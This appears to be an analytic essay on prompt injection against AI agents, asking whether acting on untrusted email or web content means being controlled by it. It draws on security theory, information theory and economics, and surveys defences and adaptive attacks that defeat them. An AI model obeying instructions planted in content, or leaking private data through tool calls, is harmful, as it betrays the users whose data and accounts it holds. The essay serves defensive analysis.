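# Can an agent act usefully on untrusted content without being steered by it?

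## The argument that reading untrusted content means being controlled by it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Agents answer email, search the web, book appointments and write code. Most of these jobs require them to read untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written. Some of those writers may be attackers. People often argue that an agent that acts on what it reads is therefore controlled by whoever wrote it.

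### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that fits most current agents. The software sends the model the conversation so far, along with a description of each available tool and its parameters. The model returns either a reply in ordinary language or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so the software decides whether to execute the request, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies to the user instead of requesting a tool call.

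Each message in the conversation has a role. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's task, and then the model's requests alternate with the tools' results. Before every query to the model, the software joins all of these messages into a single string, so an email that a tool fetched reaches the model in the same stream of text as the user's instructions.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user tells an assistant to read the last three emails and create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. The assistant has tools for reading email, sending messages and creating events. If an email contains a request to meet on Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie, the assistant makes two tool calls, one to read the emails and one to create an event with the date, time and participants from that request. If there is no meeting request, the assistant stops after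 reading the emails.

Costa and colleagues call a task like this data-dependent and give an exact test. For each possible state *d* of the mailbox, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete the task correctly, leaving out queries to the model. If a single sequence belongs to *S*(*d*) for every *d*, the task is data-independent, and the agent could choose that sequence before opening an email. Forwarding the last three emails to a colleague is data-independent if the software can pass them along unread. The meeting task is data-dependent because every correct sequence creates an event when the mailbox holds Friday's request, and none does when the mailbox holds no request, so no sequence is correct for both mailboxes.

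Prompt injection is text placed in untrusted content that makes the agent depart from its user's task. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as a database command. He writes that language models are useful because they follow instructions written in human language, but that they will follow instructions from any source that reaches them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, also apply the term to users who attack the system they are typing into. That case hardly arises with an email assistant, because it has the same access as its user, who gains nothing by tricking it. The greater risk is from strangers, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list leaking confidential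 information, sending mail in the user's name and hiding messages the user needed to see as possible attacks.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Dependence.* To be useful, an agent must let its actions depend on the content it reads.
2. *Authorship.* An attacker can write some of that content.
3. *Control.* Whatever an agent's actions depend on controls the agent.
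4. *Conclusion.* So an attacker who writes the content controls the agent.

Willison (2025) gives the best-known strong version of this argument in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a June 2025 blog post about Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' paper of the same name. He writes that an attacker who gets text in front of the model "should be considered to have complete control over what happens next". He means both the model's written output and any tool call it can make.

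Willison's phrase "should be considered" expresses a planning assumption for designers, not a claim that every injected email succeeds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who propose six design patterns for safer agents, build on a similar principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action (roughly, a tool call that changes something outside the agent or sends information out). Read literally, the principle forbids the meeting assistant from creating the calendar event, which is the only thing its user wanted.

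The dependence premise has good support, at least for some tasks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. A defence that prevents the email from having any effect on the agent's actions will also make the agent ignore a genuine approval. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, point out that an agent cannot summarise product reviews without reading what customers wrote.

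It is less clear how much of an agent's behavior has to depend on untrusted content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should let untrusted data determine which actions it takes and in what order. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, which found no task whose required operations had to come from untrusted text. In 81 percent of the tasks, an ordinary program could process the content without a language model. In the other 19 percent, a model had to interpret text but did not need to choose new operations. The meeting assistant does not fit neatly into either position, because whether it creates an event depends on the email, but the user named that action in advance. A request to read the inbox and do whatever the senders ask is different, because the senders then choose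 the agent's tasks.

The authorship premise needs little argument, since anyone who knows an email address can write to it. Attackers have also begun to target agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. The report doesn't establish how often such attempts work. Willison's trifecta post lists researchers' demonstrations of working attacks against seventeen products and services between April 2023 and June 2025, including assistants from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by closing the route through which stolen data could leave, which left the model as likely to follow a stranger's instructions as before.

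### The lethal trifecta

That pattern of fixes fits Willison's account of when an injection becomes dangerous. His "lethal trifecta" combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can follow instructions in an attacker's text and send the attacker private data. If any one is missing, the attacker can't steal data this way, even with full control of the model.

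The meeting assistant has all three. Its mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content, and its message tool can send data out. Removing the message tool may not be enough, because many calendar systems email an invitation to every participant, so the event tool can send data out too.

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent that cannot send anything out can still delete a file or accept a meeting. Meta's Agents Rule of Two widens the third element, external communication, to include changing state. Meta advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within a session if its developers want to avoid the worst consequences. Both rules more or less assume that an attacker can control the model, and address what the attacker could do with that control rather than whether it exists.

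### Influence, steering and full control

The argument goes wrong in its control premise, because "controls" can mean at least three things. *Influence* is any change in the agent's action caused by a change in the content. If the email had said Thursday, the assistant would have put the event on Thursday. Every honest sender has this kind of influence, as the user intended when setting up the assistant. *Steering* is influence that gets an attacker an action the user would have rejected, such as scheduling a meeting with someone posing as a client. *Full control* means the attacker can make the agent do anything it is able to do, including forward the whole mailbox.

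A little notation shows how far apart these are. Fix the user's task, and write *a*(*c*) for what the agent does when the content is *c*. There is influence if *a* takes at least two different values. There is steering if some *c* that an attacker could write leads to an action that the attacker wants and the user would reject. Full control requires that for every action within the agent's power there be some *c* that produces it; a mathematician would say that *a* is onto. The dependence premise establishes that *a* is not constant, the conclusion needs *a* to be onto, and plenty of functions are neither. Take an assistant that is able to forward mail, and does so when its user asks, but whose software allows only two outcomes during the meeting task: it creates a draft event or it does nothing. Which of the two happens may depend entirely on the email, and still no email can make the assistant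 forward anything. (Real models give varying answers to the same input, so *a*(*c*) is properly a probability distribution and all three notions come in degrees.)

The argument confuses causation with control, a confusion philosophers know from debates about free will. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, writes that "causation and control are not the same thing" and contrasts remote control with a ballistic trajectory. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole path but cannot correct it in flight. In an Alignment Forum post about what control is, tsvibt (2022) notes that on some loose definitions a message controls anyone who reads it and sensibly updates their beliefs, and finds this "a little counterintuitive". In computer security, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, reject noninterference, the requirement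 that changing a given input never change a given output, as too rigid for real programs. They instead define how much an attacker can learn and how much the attacker can affect.

Research on agents has started to draw similar distinctions. Chow and colleagues separate control-flow hijacking, in which injected text makes the agent perform operations outside the user's task, from outcome manipulation, in which the task stays the same but the attacker changes its result. A forum post that makes the agent export the user's private data is an example of hijacking, which they compare to running arbitrary code on someone's machine. A seller whose product page gets the agent to buy a counterfeit has manipulated an outcome. The seller has steered the agent without coming close to full control, and the buyer still loses money. The gap in the argument is therefore less reassuring than it may seem,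 because an agent can do harm without being fully controlled.

For information leaks, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a way to exclude the influence that the job itself requires. It compares the real agent with a reference agent, and deems the real one secure if an injection reveals nothing to the attacker that the reference agent would not also have revealed. Suppose an assistant accepts meetings only when the user is free. Its reply to an honest request for Friday afternoon reveals something about the user's availability. The reference agent would reveal that too, so it doesn't count against the real agent, but leaking the contents of the mailbox would.

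### How close the control premise comes to being true

In the plain loop, it is easy to see how influence could become full control. One model reads the email and chooses the next tool call from all the available tools, so nothing outside the model limits which actions the email might produce. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a formal version of this worry, in which no method can guarantee perfect prevention of injections when trusted instructions and untrusted content pass through the same internal representations without enforced separation. The limit applies only to such systems, and even there, the lack of a guarantee does not mean that an attacker always succeeds.

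Recent models resist much better than the strong version of the argument suggests. Willison himself relayed a 2026 result from Anthropic, which had hired the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the auto mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem solved. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would put the true success rate below about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. Treating each of the 72 scenarios as a single trial raises that bound to roughly 4 percent. Neither figure covers an attacker who keeps revising the text until something works. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant against a fixed set of attacks, and fewer than 1 percent succeeded. When they adapted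 the attacks to how the assistant judged its situation, 96.7 percent succeeded. That was a different system, so the result does not refute Anthropic's, but it suggests that a low success rate on a fixed test may not be an upper limit.

OpenAI has been cautious too. Fortune (2025) quotes it as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. It is wrong, then, to predict that any given email will take "complete control" of a current model, but assuming so still seems reasonable when designing a system in which only the model stands between a stranger and the tools.

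### Which premise each kind of design denies

In designs that fix the agent's actions before it opens the content, the dependence premise is false or applies only to the details of those actions. This works for the forwarding task. The meeting task needs a plan with a branch, and the agent chooses the branch based on the email, so its actions still partly depend on the content.

Checks on the content or its sender are meant to stop an attacker from writing what the agent reads, either by keeping the attacker's text away from the agent or by recognising it when it arrives. This is difficult for a mailbox that has to accept messages from strangers.

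Designers target the control premise when they have one model read untrusted data and another act, or when they attach labels that follow that data through the system. Both approaches let an email change what the agent does but restrict which changes it can make. Training a model to disregard instructions in content also targets the premise, but it makes unwanted actions less likely without ruling any of them out.

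Limiting what the agent may do after reading does not refute any of the three premises. Designers who apply the trifecta or the Rule of Two assume that an attacker may control the model, and they try to limit what the attacker would gain. A false but ordinary meeting request can get past most of these defences, because its sender needs only the influence the user meant to give every sender.

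## How much an input can move a decision, and when that does harm

Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have studied how untrusted input influences programs. Their strictest requirement, noninterference, forbids any such influence.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave the standard definition of noninterference. It models a computer system as a machine that accepts commands from several users and shows each user some output. A group of users *G* does not interfere with user *u* if removing all of *G*'s commands from any sequence of commands leaves the output *u* sees after that sequence unchanged. The definition also applies to kinds of command. If the commands that create, change and delete a certain file do not interfere with *u*, then *u* always sees the same contents when reading that file. If the file did not exist at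 the start, it will still appear not to exist when *u* tries to read it, even after someone has created it.

SRI, where both of them worked, credits the theory with giving military secrecy rules a formal foundation. For secrecy, *G* is the people who handle secrets and *u* is someone who must not learn them. The same definition also covers integrity if *G* is the attackers and the output is something they must not be able to alter.

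Kenneth Biba had described the integrity problem five years earlier, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). For Biba, a system has integrity if people can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behavior. An attacker can break it directly, by overwriting a database, or indirectly, by supplying data or code that the system then uses. Biba compares the direct attack to a knife and the indirect one to poison hidden in food. Prompt injection is an indirect attack. Biba notes that stopping such an attack requires knowing where each piece of data originally came from and how it got there. His best-known policy, strict integrity, avoids having to judge the data by forbidding a trusted program to read anything less trusted than itself, which would prevent the meeting assistant from opening a stranger's email.

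It would do no better if it opened the email and then had to satisfy noninterference. Suppose the agent's action *a*(*c*) is the same action *a*₀ for every content *c*, and let *v*(*a*, *s*) be what action *a* is worth to the user when the true situation is *s*. Then, on average,

E[*v*(*a*(*c*), *s*)] = E[*v*(*a*₀, *s*)]
≤ max over *a* of E[*v*(*a*, *s*)].

The last line is the best the agent could do by choosing one fixed action without reading the mail. If a genuine request arrives on three days in ten, an assistant that never creates an event does the right thing on the other seven. No assistant that acts the same way every day can beat that, because an assistant that isn't influenced by the content can't make use of it.

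Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference always refers to the output that a particular user sees, so a designer can require noninterference for one output and permit influence on another. For example, when an assistant forwards three emails unread, the senders fully determine the text that the colleague receives but have no influence on the choice of tool or recipient.

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) does roughly this for language-model agents. It fixes a bad event, such as the agent sending mail to an outsider, and a function *L* that extracts what the content may legitimately convey, such as the day and hour of a proposed meeting. The agent passes if replacing harmless content with hostile content that has the same *L* changes the probability of the bad event by at most some small ε. (Relative security, which compares an agent with a reference agent, has a similar aim.)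 This test is much more usable than the 1982 definition, but someone has to specify the bad event in advance. In Alpay and Alpay's experiments, the bad event is the appearance of an exact marker string, and they note that a clean result does not rule out a paraphrased leak. The test also does not limit the influence of information that *L* permits. A forged request for Friday at 3pm has the same *L* as an honest one, so an agent can act on the forgery and still pass.

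### Counting influence in bits

Information theory gives a way to measure an attacker's influence on an agent, by treating the agent as a channel with the attacker's text as input and an action as output. A deterministic channel with *N* possible outputs carries at most log₂ *N* bits per use. A yes-or-no decision carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among three options about 1.6. A meeting that can go in any of eight one-hour slots on any of 30 working days has 240 possible times, or about 7.9 bits. If the sender can also name up to two guests from an address book of 100, there are 5,051 possible guest lists, which brings the total to about 20 bits. A 500-character free-text note, with 95 possible characters at each position, carries up to about 3,300 bits.

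These are upper limits. An assistant that answers yes to one honest email in ten conveys less than half a bit per answer on average, because the answer is usually no. An attacker has no reason to behave like the average sender, so security work normally uses the channel's capacity, which is the most information the channel can convey on average under any way of choosing the inputs. Randomness in the model's choices can only lower the capacity.

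Under the data-processing inequality, processing a message cannot add information about its source, so the step that lets the least information through limits every step after it. If a model reads an email and may answer with only one of three words, the program that receives the word gets at most 1.6 bits of information about the email, regardless of how long the email is or how sophisticated the program is.

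Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies this to tool calls. Software between the model and the tools refuses any call whose capability, such as reading files or using the network, is not in a declared set *D*. The content can then produce at most |*D*| + 1 outcomes per call, counting refusal, which is at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits. With ten declared capabilities, that is about 3.5 bits. This bound is useful, but it covers only which capability a call uses. If one of the ten is sending email, the body of the message may carry thousands of bits more.

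Even a narrow channel can carry more information with repeated use. After *k* uses there are *N*ᵏ possible sequences of outputs, so the ceiling rises to *k* log₂ *N* bits. Eight calls with ten capabilities allow 11⁸ sequences, about 214 million, or nearly 28 bits. Yes-or-no decisions on twenty emails allow just over a million combinations.

Clarkson and Schneider point out in *Quantification of Integrity* that adding up the bits can overstate the total. In their example, the attacker picks a number once, and a user runs a program that reveals whichever of its binary digits the user asks for. Asking for the last digit reveals one bit, and asking for the last two reveals two. A user who does both learns two bits in total rather than three, because the second answer includes the first. The answers overlap because the attacker's number stays the same. An attacker who can send a new email every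 day can choose each one independently, and then the bits add up in full.

### Measures of undue influence

False alarms in taint analysis gave researchers a practical reason to measure an input's influence in bits well before anyone built agents. Taint analysis marks all data derived from an untrusted source and raises an alarm when marked data reaches a sensitive place, such as the memory address of the next instruction. It catches real break-ins, but it also raises false alarms because ordinary programs often let their input select one of several routines.

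Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009), in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence*, replaced the yes-or-no mark with a number. They used automated solvers to compute or closely estimate how many different values the attacker's input could put in the sensitive place, then took the base-2 logarithm to express the input's influence in bits. On a 32-bit machine, an input that can send the program to any address has 32 bits of influence, whereas one that can only choose among eight routines has 3. They found that they could use this measure to distinguish real attacks from false alarms. Their work is probably the closest precedent for separating influence from full control in an agent.

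Clarkson and Schneider distinguish two kinds of damage to integrity. *Contamination* is the amount of information about untrusted inputs that someone can learn from the trusted inputs and outputs. For a deterministic program whose other inputs are all fixed, it equals Newsome and colleagues' measure. *Suppression* is the amount of information about the correct output that is lost. They illustrate the difference with three programs that are each supposed to output a trusted value *t*. The first outputs *t* alongside an untrusted value *u*, which contaminates the result but loses no information about *t*. The second scrambles *t* with random noise, which loses information about *t* but adds none from an attacker. The third scrambles *t* with *u*, which causes both contamination and suppression.

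Both kinds can occur in a calendar. If the assistant books the right meeting but copies the sender's advertising slogan into the description, the slogan is contamination. If a sender's email makes the assistant overwrite the user's dental appointment, the calendar also loses that appointment. Clarkson and Schneider count the whole slogan even if the user never looks at it, because contamination measures what is in the output, not how anyone uses it.

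### Why bits do not measure harm

The number of bits an input supplies limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, but the harm depends on what those outcomes are. Suppose an assistant reads a supplier's email and decides whether to pay a $50,000 invoice. The email supplies at most one bit to that decision, but a wrong payment costs $50,000. The 500-character note in a private calendar can carry 3,300 times as many bits, yet the worst it can normally do is mislead the person who reads it.

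Let *v*(*a*, *s*) be the value to the user of action *a* in situation *s*, and let *a*\*(*s*) be the best action in that situation. The user's loss from action *a* is then *v*(*a*\*(*s*), *s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*). The most harm an attacker can do is the largest such loss among the actions that some content could trigger. The number of actions doesn't appear in that expression. If one of the 240 calendar slots clashes with a court hearing, blocking that slot lowers the capacity by less than a hundredth of a bit but may remove nearly all of the danger. Blocking 200 harmless slots instead would lower the capacity much more without reducing the worst-case loss.

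The number of bits a channel can carry still limits some attacks. Full control of an agent requires at least as many distinguishable outputs as the agent has actions, so a channel with three outputs cannot give anyone full control of an agent with forty tools. Similarly, a channel that carries 20 bits in total cannot leak a full, randomly chosen 128-bit key. But it can leak a short secret, such as whether two companies are about to merge, which takes only one bit and which people have gone to prison for trading on.

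Theorists have a way to account for the stakes of a leak. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) describes a framework that represents the attacker's goals with a gain function, which scores each possible action for each possible secret. The leak is then the increase in the attacker's expected gain. The same approach would also work for integrity if the function scored the agent's actions by their harm to the user. Somebody would have to supply those scores, because they can't be calculated from the channel alone.

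### A reader that never takes data for instructions

The argument so far doesn't depend on why the content influences the agent. Prompt injection works because a model follows text that it should only have read. But an attacker might still be able to steer a perfect reasoner, which wouldn't make this mistake. From an email with instructions to send money, such a reasoner would learn that someone had written those instructions, and it would revise its beliefs by the rules of probability.

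I. J. Good (1967), in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, gave a reason to think that reading is safe for such a reasoner. He proved that someone who maximises expected value never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before deciding. After reading *c*, the reasoner picks the best action given *c*. That action is at least as good, given *c*, as whatever it would have done without reading. Averaging over all the contents it might have found gives

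Σ P(*c*) · max over *a* of E[*v*(*a*, *s*) | *c*] ≥ max over *a* of E[*v*(*a*, *s*)].

The two sides differ only if some content would lead the reasoner to a better action than its default. The benefit therefore comes from the content's influence on the action. This is the same result as the one about noninterference, reached from the opposite direction.

The guarantee holds on average, so a single reading can still mislead. Soares and colleagues give an example in which a program reports the true answer to a yes-or-no question two times in three. Someone with no prior opinion sees "yes", concludes that yes is twice as likely as no, and guesses yes, but the true answer is no. The person reasoned correctly, and reading the report raised the chance of a correct guess from a half to two thirds.

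Good's theorem also rests on assumptions that an inbox can break. One is that reading takes no time, effort or money. Another is that the reasoner's beliefs are accurate, because the expected gain from reading is calculated from its own probabilities. A reasoner with false beliefs about who writes to it will expect to gain from reading and may lose. The theorem also assumes that what people write doesn't depend on whether the reasoner will read it, which is doubtful when the writers have their own plans. A company known to pay small invoices without argument will receive more of them, and people have little reason to send a threatening letter to someone who never opens them.

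### Senders who want something

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something the reader does not and wants a somewhat different decision from the one the reader would choose. The sender can say anything without penalty, and the reader cannot verify any of it. Economists call this cheap talk.

For example, a client has to book a contractor for a job that needs anything from 0 to 10 days, with every length equally likely. The client wants to book exactly the right number, and the client's loss is the square of the error. The contractor knows the right number but always wants one day more. The client can't trust exact figures, because the contractor would then add a day to each. Crawford and Sobel's method finds the most informative arrangement in which neither side gains by changing its behavior. In it, the contractor says only whether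 the job is shorter or longer than three days, and the client books 1.5 or 6.5 days. If the job needs exactly three days, the contractor wants four, which is 2.5 days from both bookings, so the contractor gains nothing by misreporting.

Even this coarse message reduces the client's typical error (the root of the average squared error) from about 2.9 days to about 1.8. If the contractor wanted 2.5 extra days or more, no information would get through, and the client would do best to ignore everything the contractor wrote. With a one-day bias, the contractor can convey at most one bit, even in pages of argument. A reasoner who understands the sender's motives can therefore limit the sender's influence without software controls. However, it has to know how large the bias is, and people who write to a stranger's assistant do not usually declare theirs.

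*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a sender who cannot lie but chooses what to investigate. In its main example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. Before looking into a case, the prosecutor commits to a method of investigation, which the judge also knows, and must report whatever it finds.

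Without any investigation the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. A complete investigation would convict the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a method that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 60 people, of whom 30 are guilty. The judge now sees an even chance of guilt, has no reason to prefer acquittal, and convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that ties go the prosecutor's way. If they didn't, a very slightly more accurate method would have almost the same effect.)

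| Per 100 defendants | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Complete investigation | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best method, judge convicts at 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Prosecutor's best method, judge convicts at 90% | 33 | 3 | 97 |

The prosecutor designed the method to get as many convictions as the judge would accept. It raises the conviction rate from zero to 60 percent, but the judge is right 70 percent of the time either way. Good's theorem holds, because the judge loses nothing by listening. The judge learns about 0.28 bits per case about guilt, but this doesn't make the verdicts more accurate.

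Whether this is steering depends on what it means for the judge to "reject" an action. The judge accepts every conviction on the evidence presented, but would reject 30 of them if he knew the facts. Those convictions presumably harm the 30 innocent people who go to prison, but the judge counts no net loss because he gives the same weight to a wrongful acquittal. An agent's user could likewise be no worse off on average, by the agent's own scoring, while the agent's decisions serve someone else.

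The last row of the table applies the same reasoning to a stricter judge, who convicts only when guilt is at least 90 percent likely. The prosecutor can then obtain at most 0.3/0.9, or about 33 convictions per 100, and only by choosing a method that rarely incriminates the innocent. A higher standard of proof therefore limits what the sender can get and also makes the sender supply better evidence. That seems to be a decent argument for setting a high standard of proof before an agent makes a payment based on an email, at least where the sender can provide something better than an assertion.

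The example depends on the judge knowing the prosecutor's method. Suppose the judge believes that the investigation never incriminates an innocent person, when in fact it incriminates everyone. The judge then convicts all 100 defendants and is right in 30 cases, but would have been right in 70 by ignoring the prosecutor. The floor from Good's theorem is only as reliable as the reader's beliefs about how the evidence was produced. The example also assumes that reports are truthful, that the judge starts with the correct probability, and that nobody else supplies evidence. An email assistant can rely on very few of these assumptions, because it receives messages from an unknown mix of people using unknown methods. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a limit for the case in which honest and hostile situations look exactly alike.

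### True statements that an adversary selects

Checking that each statement is true does not remove the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but can choose which ones to say. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones.

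The same true statement about a box can raise or lower the odds that it holds a diamond, depending on the arguer's rule for choosing what to mention. As an invented example, suppose ten independent marks each appear on 60 percent of boxes with diamonds and 40 percent of empty ones. Finding one of these marks by chance multiplies the odds of a diamond by 1.5. If the arguer always names one favorable mark when there is one, hearing about it multiplies the odds by only about 1.006, since nearly every box has at least one. If the arguer always lists every favorable mark and lists only the blue stamp, the other nine must be missing, and the odds fall by a factor of about 26.

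Abram Demski's post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how badly a reasoner can fare if it leaves out this step. The post considers an idealised mathematician whose beliefs are probabilities that a computer can calculate, and who updates on each theorem as its proof arrives. An adversary chooses which proofs to present, all of them valid. For a wide range of unsettled statements, the adversary can push the mathematician's confidence as low or as high as it likes, and then back again.

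In the simplest version of the proof, the adversary takes an unsettled statement *A* and looks for a theorem *B* that the mathematician would consider less than 50 percent likely if *A* were true. It then presents a proof that *A* implies *B*, which is valid because any statement implies a theorem. The mathematician has to discard every case in which *A* is true and *B* is false. These were more than half of the cases in which *A* is true, so the odds on *A* fall by more than half. Ten such proofs take *A* from even odds to less than one chance in a thousand, and applying the same procedure to the negation of *A* raises the odds again. The adversary never runs out of suitable theorems. If it did, the mathematician's probabilities could be used to write a program that separates provable statements from refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no such program exists.

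Demski's real-life comparison is the axiom of choice, a basic assumption of set theory. It implies that one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). People who learn this sometimes trust the axiom less, although they have learned only something true about it.

Demski also reports a remark from a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI, that the mathematician updates on the theorem without considering that somebody selected it. A visitor who sees only blue balls come out of a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether someone is picking at random or picking out the blue ones. At the time, Demski had not found a good way to account for selection in the mathematics.

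Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents a partial escape found by Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat's mathematician assumes that nature reveals truths by drawing sentences at random from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a nonzero probability, and skipping any that contradict earlier ones by simple propositional logic. An unsettled sentence *S* could always be drawn next, however many proofs the adversary has presented, so its probability stays between μ(*S*) and 1 − μ(not-*S*). The mathematician's beliefs also eventually converge, and their limit depends only on which sentences the adversary eventually reveals, not on their order.

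The protection is weaker than the name "untrollable" suggests. A commenter on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) observed that the probabilities in μ have to sum to one, so only finitely many sentences can have a useful floor. At most 100 sentences can have a floor of 1 percent, and for nearly all the others the adversary can still move the probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1 until the question is settled. Another commenter pointed out that the mathematician never learns from the pattern in what it is shown. If someone keeps revealing blue blocks from a pile that it believes to be mostly red, it will keep expecting the next block to be red.

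## Why language models take content for instructions

A language model has no built-in step that makes it treat an email purely as evidence about the world, as Good's ideal reasoner does. It may weigh a sentence in the email as a claim or follow it as an instruction, depending largely on its training. Developers have spent several years trying to prevent the second response through training or filtering, and the models of late 2026 resist such instructions much better than those of a year earlier.

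### One sequence of tokens

Ordinary software can separate commands from data before any data arrives. For example, a website that looks up customers by name is vulnerable to SQL injection if it pastes the visitor's text into a database command. The standard fix is a prepared statement. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and the database parses that command. The program then sends the name separately, and the database uses it only to fill the placeholder. If a visitor types a command, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name.

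*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, contrasts ordinary programs, which keep their inputs isolated, with agents, which put theirs in a single context where only separators divide one message from the next. The model reads that context as a sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words, and the separators are tokens too.

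Nearly all current language models are transformers, which repeatedly update a list of numbers for each token by mixing in information from the tokens before it. In simplified form, the mixing step for token *i* is

*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · *V* *x*ⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ).

Here *x*ⱼ is the list of numbers for token *j*, *V* is a table of learned numbers, and *s*ᵢⱼ is a learned score for how much token *j* matters to token *i*. The sums run over every token up to *i*. The model uses the same *V* and the same scoring rule whoever wrote the token, and because an exponential is never zero, every earlier token gets some weight. Training can teach the model to score text differently when it follows a "tool result" marker, but the calculation has no step that allows that text to affect the date of an event and prevents it from affecting which tool the model chooses.

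The markers can be quite secure. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecPO* that well-written software stops any message from breaking out of its role, so a stranger's email cannot contain the genuine marker that opens a user's turn. The model can therefore reliably detect where the email begins and ends. But it learned how to use that information as a habit in training, and no software enforces the habit.

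### Marking the text and ranking the instructions

The easiest remedy to apply involves no training. Software alters the untrusted text to mark its origin throughout, for instance by putting an unusual character between the words, and the developer's instructions explain what the mark means. Microsoft calls this spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it among Microsoft's current defences. When Microsoft researchers introduced it in 2024, it cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks on GPT models from more than 50 percent to less than 2 percent. But the mark works only if the model follows the developer's instructions about it, which an attacker can try to override.

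In 2024, OpenAI researchers tried to build the distinction between instructions and content into the model with an instruction hierarchy, which ranked the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then text from tools. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on synthetic conversations, training it to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with the higher ones. When the two conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The trained model resisted attacks better, including some kinds that weren't in its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

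### Preference training

Meta SecAlign (2025) uses pairs of answers instead of a ranking. Its developers started with a general collection of exercises, each with an instruction and data to apply it to. They inserted the instruction from one exercise at the beginning or end of another exercise's data. The good answer carries out the original instruction, and the bad answer carries out the inserted one. The original model writes both answers, so nobody has to label them by hand.

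The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. Let *R* be the probability of the good answer divided by the probability of the bad one. For each exercise, training minimises

−log σ(*m*), with *m* = β · log(*R*_model / *R*_reference),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a small constant. The reference is the original, undefended model. Comparing against it keeps the new model from drifting so far that it forgets how to do useful work.

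This training recipe worked well against fixed attacks but barely helped against an attacker that could revise its text. Chen and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model, and tested the model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Training cut the success rate of a standard fixed attack from 26.9 percent to 2.2 percent. When an automated attacker could revise its text up to 800 times per task, it succeeded in 78.8 percent of tasks against the trained model, compared with 81.3 percent against the original.

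That gap is typical. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attackers, who adjust their text to each defence, had defeated twelve published defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The earlier figures looked better largely because of how researchers ran their tests. Of the 37 attack papers Wang and colleagues collected, 14 used automated search, but the tests of defences still relied mainly on fixed templates.

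### Adversarial training

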